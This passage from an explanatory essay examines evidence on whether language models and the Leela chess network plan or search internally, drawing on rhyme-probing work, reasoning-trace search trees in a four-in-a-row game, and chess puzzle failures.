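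*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that the models it tested contained information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But most of them, including versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters, still relied on the last word of the previous line when they produced the rhyme. A model that uses "grab it" in this way may not have chosen "rabbit" in advance. A probe's success in reading a future word from a network is therefore weak evidence of planning unless changing that information also changes what the network writes.

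### Search in written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning can search for much longer, but they may not make good use of this ability. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game won by the first player to place four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used another model, GPT-5, to extract every move and reply considered in each trace.

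The models searched in their writing, and those that considered more moves tended to win more often. One model searched more and won more when only its effort setting was raised. But the searches were shallow. The deepest line a model considered averaged 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with earlier estimates of four to six for people. Considering more first moves was associated with winning, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

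Even when the models wrote out deeper lines, they mostly didn't act on them. Chen, Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's move from its own search, once using the whole search and once judging only the position after each first move. The shallow version predicted better for every model. It alone was right in 1,236 cases, and the full version alone was right in 512. Deleting parts of the written reasoning also affected the choice of move mainly when those parts dealt with shallow lines.

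These results come from one small game and from models whose complete reasoning was available, which excluded the strongest commercial models. We can't infer from them how deeply the models behind the mathematical finds of 2026 searched. But they show that a written search can be partly ineffective, just as Leela's late layers can override the move its look-ahead supports.

### Which failures occurred

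A network that relies only on learned heuristics should fail when a position resembles one that calls for a different move. Some of Leela's failures fit this prediction. It favored safe moves over winning sacrifices, ranked an immediate checkmate second, and played worse on shuffled boards. But heuristics alone don't easily explain why its choice of a knight move depends so heavily on the square where a rook will land two moves later, or why interfering with one line of play makes it switch to another.

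Lin and colleagues found that short combinations cause few problems and longer ones cause more, as we would expect from shallow look-ahead. Of the puzzles whose solutions Leela found and then rejected, 45.6 percent end in checkmate, about half of those in only two moves. A full search that determined the network's output would almost never miss a checkmate within its depth. The best explanation is probably that learned heuristics pick out a few promising lines, look-ahead follows some of them for a few moves, and other heuristics can still overrule the result.

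This falls far short of the search that produced the training data, but it was enough to predict its results quite well. So at least in chess, a predictor can do well at predicting most of what an optimizer finds without repeating the search.

### From chess to proofs and exploits

Chess is a favorable case for learning to look ahead. The pieces always move in the same way, so a component that helps with the third move can also help with the fifth and seventh. A program can also list all the legal moves. Theorem proving is a less favorable case because nobody can list the ideas that might prove a theorem, and a proof may use a definition its author invented for the purpose.

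The training data were also much richer than published work in mathematics or security. Stockfish scored every legal move, whereas a paper usually describes only the approach that worked. In a smaller experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, a network trained on the scores of all moves solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 65.7 percent for one trained only on Stockfish's chosen moves. They think most of this gap arose because scoring every move provides about 30 times as many examples. Published proofs are more like the data set of chosen moves, and far fewer proofs than chess positions are available.

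These differences suggest that ordinary text would teach a network less about searching than chess did. But large language models have many more parameters than Leela's 109 million, and they learn from texts on almost every subject. A general procedure for comparing alternatives might be more useful to them than to a network that only plays chess, and they may not fail on graphs as small networks did.

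Much of the search behind the 2026 discoveries was spread over many forward passes. The models that produced the unit distance and zeta function results could write down a failed attempt and start again, which a network predicting the next token of a finished proof can't do.
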